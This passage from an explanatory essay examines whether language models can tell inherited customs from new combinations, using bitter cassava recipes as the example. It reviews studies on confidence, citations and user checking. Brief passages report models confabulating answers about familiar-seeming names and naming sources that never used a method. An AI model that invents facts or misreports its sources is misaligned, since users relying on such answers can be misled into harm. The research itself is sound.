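| The model's own quicker method | Never as a whole, though each step is common | No | Uncertain |

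Kalai and colleagues give a related reason for the second row. Large bodies of text contain many factual errors, and models can replicate them. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions. Models can also favor correct answers that follow a pattern over scattered mistakes, so frequency is not the only influence.

A model could easily be too confident about a new combination. Each step in a recipe may be likely because many recipes continue that way, but these probabilities measure how natural the text is, and the danger lies in how the steps act together. Anthropic's researchers found something similar with names. The Claude model they studied declined to answer by default, but a feature that responds to familiar names could switch off that default. This sometimes happened with a name the model recognised but had no other information about, and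 the model then made something up. Cassava is a familiar word, so it might have the same effect on a question about an unfamiliar way of preparing it, though nobody has tested this.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probabilities behind its words. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, in four models, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later stand by an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. According to research summarised in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models work out their confidence while they answer and store it until someone asks, much like the source trace. On some questions the paper mentions, stated confidence was close to useless, but probes of a model's internal numbers still picked out right answers better than chance.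 *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two explanations. Stated confidence may simply repeat the probabilities of the words in the answer, or it may involve a further check of how well the answer fits the question.

Models may inherit part of their confident tone from their training text. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied which training documents influence the confidence a model states. For each question, they collected ten documents similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability and the reply. They then compared the estimated influence of every document in one set with that of every document in the other. In the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, documents about the subject won only 0.78 comparisons for every one they lost, so texts about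 confidence often had more influence. In the 7-billion-weight version, documents about the subject won 1.42 for every loss. Influence estimates are noisy, and the difference between two closely related models makes it hard to generalise, but the result is consistent with the idea that models can learn how people sound when they are sure.

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, tested whether memorising problems makes a model overestimate its abilities. Each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it classified as solvable, and then confirmed this in a second check. The researchers altered the problems by replacing technical terms with equivalents, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15%. They then asked the same model to solve each altered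 problem or reject it as beyond its abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46% of the altered problems, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each rejected 79%.

Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had drawn their confidence from memorised problems. That is plausible, but they did not check whether the original problems were in the training text. They also inspected only about a tenth of the altered problems by hand, and changing every number in a medical problem could make it nonsensical. If their reading is right, the models became less confident when problems were unfamiliar, but the unfamiliarity was mostly in the wording and numbers, and the reasoning needed was supposed to be the same. A cook relying on the models' confidence might be warned about an old custom described in unusual terms but not about a new method described in ordinary ones.

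### The missing test

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) says that knowing when to trust a model's output requires distinguishing recall from creation. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether models can sort their own statements into restatements and new combinations. The closest experiments are about documents, who supplied a word, or other people's ideas.

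One obstacle is finding out which statements are new. A developer can't tell just from the probability a model assigns to a sentence. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* cites a careful evaluation in which most methods for telling whether a text was in a large model's training data did barely better than chance. Even a search of public training text can miss a custom that the text describes in different words.

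A cleaner design would create the record instead of searching for it. Researchers could invent a poisonous root that appears in no real text, along with 200 three-step ways of preparing it. They would then further train two copies of an open model. Both copies would train on descriptions of each step by itself. Copy A would also train on accounts of villagers using the first 100 complete methods, and copy B on accounts of the other 100. For each method, the researchers would write a request that the method satisfies, such as preparing the root before nightfall with one pot. They would give all 200 requests to both copies and ask each copy whether its answer repeats a method from its training text or combines steps from different methods.

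The same method would be inherited for one copy and new for the other. If the copies judged only by how traditional a method sounds, they would give it the same label and score about 50% across the 200 methods. If a copy judged 200 methods, half inherited and half new for that copy, it would be unlikely to score above about 57% by luck.

The test would need a few checks:

- Before the main questions, the researchers should name a village and ask each copy for its method, to confirm that the copy has learned it. *Priced Guidance* (2026) uses a similar check for research papers, giving a model only the title and asking for the contents. Average recall by Claude Opus 5 fell from 87.9 out of 100 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for those from December.
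- A separate model should see the same requests and answers and guess the labels. By Song and colleagues' definition, a copy shows introspection only if it does better than this outsider, or equally well with less effort.
- The researchers should ask some questions straight away and others much later in the conversation, since the models in Ranjan and colleagues' experiments did so much worse after a delay.
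- A probe should try to read the difference from the copies' internal numbers, as Brink and colleagues' probe did for documents and memory. It might succeed even if the copies' own reports fail.

There is some reason to think the probe would find something. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see the model first represent that Dallas is in Texas and then connect this to Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. In that case, at least, the researchers could detect the model joining two facts, although the question itself is hardly new.

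How much a successful result would help the cook depends on how often the model produces new combinations. Suppose a model flags 90% of its new combinations and wrongly flags 10% of its restated customs. If half of its answers are new combinations, 90% of the flagged answers and 10% of the unflagged ones are new. If only one answer in twenty is new, about two thirds of the flags are false alarms, but fewer than 1% of the unflagged answers are new. A cook who asks for established recipes could therefore largely rely on the absence of a flag, but one who keeps asking for quicker recipes could not, because more of the answers would be new.

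## Whether users can tell

Models can't reliably flag their own new combinations, so the cook has to judge the two cassava answers by their wording, any sources given, and some experience of cooking. A cue helps only if it turns up more often with one kind of answer than with the other.

### Cues on the screen

Fluency does not help users tell whether an answer restates a custom or offers a new combination. If 98% of answers of each kind read smoothly, smooth prose does not change the odds that a cook's answer is one or the other.

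A confident tone is nearly as uninformative, but readers may still take it as a sign of general agreement. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that people hear a model's advice as scientific consensus because the model writes in an encyclopedic style, mentions "studies" and often frames its replies as summaries of existing views. These are features of style, which a model can apply to any claim.

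Readers can judge some answers well by whether the answers fit what they already know. Anyone who has kept a snake plant alive will doubt an instruction to water it every day. With bitter cassava, this test can mislead them. The two-day rest in the Tukanoan procedure looks pointless to an outsider, while "soak for less time and dry for longer" sounds sensible. Every step of the quicker method is also familiar, so a cook who checks the steps one by one will not learn whether anybody has used them together.

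The cook's own question is probably the most useful cue to whether a method is customary or new. A cook who asks how people prepare bitter cassava is asking for a custom, but one who asks for a faster way with different steps has asked the model to depart from custom, and should expect an untried method unless something shows otherwise. The difference is simple to notice, but the cook can easily forget it an hour later, when looking only at the recipe.

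### What a learner sees in a village

A girl who learns to prepare cassava from her grandmother learns much more than the steps. She can count the households that do it the same way. She sees her grandmother eat the food, and she knows which families have sick children. If a neighbour skips a night of soaking and the family vomits, she hears about it. She can also ask what people do when the river is low or the roots are small, and get an answer from someone who has had to deal with it.

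The players in Saral and colleagues' slider experiment had a simple version of this, since they saw the previous settings and their payoffs. Suppose again that payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A newcomer who sees five settings and their payoffs can copy the best one, which is worth 0.83 on average. If the payoffs are hidden, the newcomer can only copy a setting at random, which is worth 0.5 on average. Similarly, someone reading a recipe on a screen can't see how good the dish is.

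The reader of a model's answer also can't see the other readers. A thousand cooks might get much the same quick recipe in a month, each in a private conversation. If some of them fall ill, the next cook's answer won't change unless somebody connects the cases and writes about them. Someone learning to cook in the village has little chance of noticing slow harms, but can see the quick ones and how many people have accepted the risk.

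People seem to want this kind of evidence. In interviews for Warren, Eser and colleagues' *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), one chatbot user explained what makes a source credible: "Knowing people used it before, knowing that it's provided accuracy for years."

### How often people question an answer

Users who can't see the evidence for an answer can still ask for it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often people do, using 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations were in English, and users had either shared them publicly or agreed to their collection. A language model sorted the replies. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of those replies, 28.7% questioned the answer, either by asking for support ("What is your source?") or by disputing it. The rest showed no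 visible doubt.

The real rate of doubt could be higher or lower than the measured rate. The records do not show whether a user clicked a link or looked something up elsewhere, so some users who appeared to accept an answer may have checked it carefully. The data also leave out answers that received no reply. These are usually the last in a conversation and often the ones users act on, so some acceptance may go uncounted. One person checked a sample of the model's labels and agreed with about nine in ten of those marked as questioning, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

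Answers often mention an authority without giving a way to consult it. Biswas and Lin's software found phrases that invoke research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers, and a web address in 1.33%. Correcting for the software's false alarms lowers the first share to about 21%, still about sixteen times the share with an address. Some links may have disappeared when users exported their conversations. The records also end in 2025, and assistants that search the web before answering probably show more links now. But phrases like "researchers recommend" were at most weakly correlated with the presence of a link (0.03).

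The wording of an answer had little to do with whether people questioned it. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 4% higher. Refusals had a larger association, since each ratio roughly doubled. The subject of the conversation and how far it had gone predicted the user's reaction better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted it well. (On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they scored 0.59 and 0.55.)

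Doubt was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem were nearly three times as likely to be in this group as those that began with writing. That makes sense, because a programmer who runs faulty code sees an error message within seconds. The cook gets no such message from cassava that does its damage slowly, so this prompt to ask questions is missing where it would matter most.

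### Displays that are meant to help

Researchers have tried adding information to the screen, and most have measured what people then believed. Few have measured what people did.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a display for statements about website visits, such as what share of shoppers abandon their baskets. It links each number to the steps that produced it, for example "select mobile users in South Africa, then count those who reached the checkout". In two online experiments, each with 90 people whose work involved data analysis, participants rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the statements, a third also saw the code and its output, and a third saw the linked steps.

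In the first experiment, all ten statements were true. People who saw only the statements rated them 0.93 on average, compared with 2.44 for those who also saw the code and 2.55 for those who also saw the linked steps. More than half of the code group had little or no coding experience, so just seeing an explanation may have reassured some of them, although they could also have checked the numbers against the output. The second experiment contained four false statements.

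| What participants saw | Average rating of true statements | Average rating of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The statement and the code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The statement and the linked steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without help, people rated the false statements slightly higher than the true ones. The linked steps made them much better at telling the two apart, but the display also marked each error in red. The result therefore shows that people believe a correct warning, not that they would find an unmarked error by reading the steps. Law and colleagues also note that they measured perceived accuracy, not decisions.

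A similar display for the cook could show the source of each step in a recipe and mark in red that no source describes all the steps together. Someone, probably the developer, would first have to establish that no such source exists.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour by asking 26 scientists and engineers at NASA to edit two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about research on Mars missions. Each person used the PaperTrail display for one draft and an ordinary display with highlighted source passages for the other. The PaperTrail display splits a model's answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in a set of research papers, and points out unsupported claims and findings the answer omitted.

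With PaperTrail, trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. To measure how much people relied on the draft, the researchers compared it with the edited version:

reliance = 1 − (number of word changes) / (number of words in the longer text)

Common words such as "the" did not count. If a draft has 200 words that count and an editor replaces 50 of them, reliance is 0.75. Average reliance was 0.73 with the ordinary display and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference well within chance. People trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text.

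Lack of time may explain part of this, since the researchers suggested about 20 minutes for each draft and participants found PaperTrail harder to use. The measure is also crude because it counts changes whether or not they corrected anything, and someone who checks a sentence and finds it sound is right to leave it alone. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons such as rushing or technical delays, so the remaining 26 were probably more diligent than most users. Even so, if a display only makes users uneasy about an answer, it has not kept them from relying on it.

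The largest experiment tested simpler signals. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a question and its answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots carried a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. Others combined icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree", which is a direct claim of consensus.

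On a five-point scale, people who saw any signal of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77, and people who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right answers were also rated at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The researchers had assigned the signals without regard to whether the answer was right, yet the signals affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer made a measurable difference to trust. The effects may have been so small because participants saw only one static image and had no decision to make. Participants also learned the truth within minutes, whereas a cook may not learn it for years.

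People also read their own meanings into such signals. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, and one took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its work, so she didn't need to. Khan and Wester (2026) found the same problem in *Seeing the Hivemind* with a display that comes closer to showing consensus. The display asks a model the same question twelve times, maps the replies and colours the area where they cluster. Before any explanation, 4 of 16 users understood that the coloured area marked the most common replies, while 6 thought it marked the best ones. Even a user who reads the map correctly learns only what one model tends to produce.

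*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a separate experiment in which people's agreement with a model on factual questions rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its answers. The model was always right in that task, so the result doesn't show whether people can tell which answers to accept.

### Why a citation is weak evidence of consensus

A citation shows at most that one source contains the claim. For a well-known custom, that source may be typical, or it may be the only one that makes the claim. Suppose fifty web pages discuss how to prepare bitter cassava, and each has a 2% chance of recommending a particular shortcut. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. A model that searches for "quick cassava method" will tend to find and cite that page, and the user won't see the other forty-nine.

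How often a chatbot cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro cited a source least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but came third in accuracy with 93.7%. GPT-5 cited one in 97.8% of its answers but came fifth, with 85.0%. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which could easily arise by chance, though six systems are too few to rule out a real relationship. The comparison is also between chatbots, so it does not show whether a given chatbot is more reliable when it cites a source.

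In 32.7% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot had found a source on the right subject that gave different details. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who come from India. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but models answered from English sources that gave 10–12%, apparently for a different scope and period. Someone who followed the link would have found the number there. Similarly, a cook who checked an answer against a recipe for mild cassava would find that every step matched, even if the recipe was wrong for the cassava they had.

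Several citations should be stronger evidence than one only if the sources are independent, and readers tend not to ask whether they are. *Any consensus will do* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2018) describes a failure to distinguish true consensus from false. *The Illusion of Consensus*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*, reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement came from a false consensus as when it came from independent primary sources. If a model lists five pages that all repeat one field report, most readers will probably treat them as five independent sources.

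### Seeming new and being new

Readers also judge some answers to be original. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 product ideas that business students proposed in 2021 with 200 that GPT-4 generated in 2023. The products had to be for college students and cost no more than 50 dollars. About twenty people rated each idea's novelty "relative to other products you have seen", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0% (not at all novel) to 100% (extremely novel).

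The students' ideas averaged 40.6% for novelty. GPT-4's averaged 36.7% when it had only the assignment, and 36.1% when the prompt also included six successful ideas from earlier classes. All three averages lie between "slightly" and "moderately" novel, and the gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was 10 to 12 points. People were more willing to buy GPT-4's ideas than the students'. GPT-4 is an old model. In the same paper, newer models produced more varied sets of ideas, though still less varied than people's, but variety within a set is different from the novelty of any one idea.

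Terwiesch and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that GPT-4 does not rely too heavily on existing products. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because raters can only recognise products they have come across. Suppose a proposed gadget already exists and one person in a hundred has seen it. The chance that none of twenty raters has seen it is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, and in that case the gadget would get the same ratings as if it were new.

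*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, notes that a judge's impression of novelty measures an idea against what the judge has read, which is different from comparing it with earlier work. Some studies hide who wrote a proposal and even out its style, which removes one source of bias but doesn't fill gaps in the judge's reading. This is how experts who rated AI research proposals could find them novel while others, told to look for borrowing, found uncredited sources.

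Checking properly whether an idea is new takes a lot of work. In a study of systems that check research proposals, Liu and colleagues had people review 45 ideas that should have been new, because researchers later pursued them. For each idea, one person read 20 abstracts and decided whether any of those papers had already done much the same thing. The reviewers judged that 17 of the 45 had already been done. Some of the 45 were in the sample because an automatic check had flagged them. After correcting for that, Liu and colleagues estimate that only about 60% of the full set of 400 ideas were new relative to the papers they were compared with. Experts also often disagree about such judgements.

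Cooks can misjudge cassava recipes in both directions. A cook in Europe who has never heard of resting the pulp for two days may find the Tukanoan method exotic and therefore risky, though families have lived on cassava prepared this way for generations. The quick recipe looks ordinary because each of its steps is familiar. How familiar a recipe seems doesn't show whether the whole procedure removes enough cyanide to make the cassava safe.

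### Three questions and one check

A cook could ask the model who does this, how long they have done it, and with what result, all of which a village learner would have seen. The cook would then check one of the answers against a source other than the model.

A good reply about the customary method might mention the women of Bas-Zaire, their four-night minimum and the absence of reported konzo, all of which the cook can confirm in the study by Banea and colleagues.

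The most helpful reply about the quicker method is "I don't know of anyone who uses the whole procedure." The cook can then treat it as untested and start with a test batch. The model might instead give evidence for single steps, such as a village that dries its flour in the sun. It might also name a village that never used the method, since models' reports about their own sources are unreliable.

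An outside search separates customs from new combinations better than the model's own claims about who uses a method. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the answers a cook receives are customs and half are new combinations. The model names people who use the method for 95% of the customs and, wrongly, for 40% of the new combinations. An answer that comes with named people is therefore a custom about 70% of the time. Suppose also that a search finds an independent description of the complete method for 80% of those customs but only 5% of those new combinations. An answer with both named people and an independent description is a custom about 97% of the time. If the cook keeps asking for shortcuts, so that only one answer in ten is a custom, that 97% drops to about 81%.

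The wording of the questions matters, because "who does this?" implies that somebody does. When Suzgun and colleagues added false details to their questions, chatbots that had scored 88–96% on the accurate versions scored 19–70%, and the most susceptible one accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. It is safer to begin with "Do you know of anyone who has used this whole method?" and to make clear that "no" is an acceptable reply.

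The question about results matters most of the three. Suppose the quicker method is the one-night soak of Bandundu, which some women had probably used for more than ten years by 1989. A cook who asked only who used it and for how long would be reassured, and would never learn about the konzo. Soon after its invention, the wetting method would have had a short record of use but good results.

The practice fails for customs that nobody wrote down, because a search finds nothing and a sound method looks like an invention. In the example above, 24% of the customs would fail one stage or the other. That mistake usually means making a test batch, which is reasonable if a laboratory is within reach but a heavy burden otherwise. The practice can also pass a bad method if the cook finds a page about the mild variety, or a page that itself came from a language model. It also takes effort, and some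 of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted that they would skip a source when in a hurry.

Users may at least be willing to check answers outside the chatbot. In a survey of 1,000 American users by the same team, searching online was the most common way of checking an answer, and asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common. But respondents were describing their own habits. They also cared less about low-confidence warnings for everyday matters, such as recipes, than for medical advice, and a question about bitter cassava belongs in both categories.

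Nobody seems to have tested the three questions together. An experiment could reuse the invented poisonous root from the previous section, with one model trained on records of some complete methods but not others. The researchers would build a small library of documents about the root, then give volunteers a mixture of restated and newly combined recipes. One group would chat freely, another would ask "Are you sure?", and a third would ask the three questions and look up one reply. PaperTrail's result suggests that asking volunteers how far they trust each recipe would not be enough, so each would get a limited number of laboratory tests. The researchers would record which recipes the volunteers chose to test before serving.
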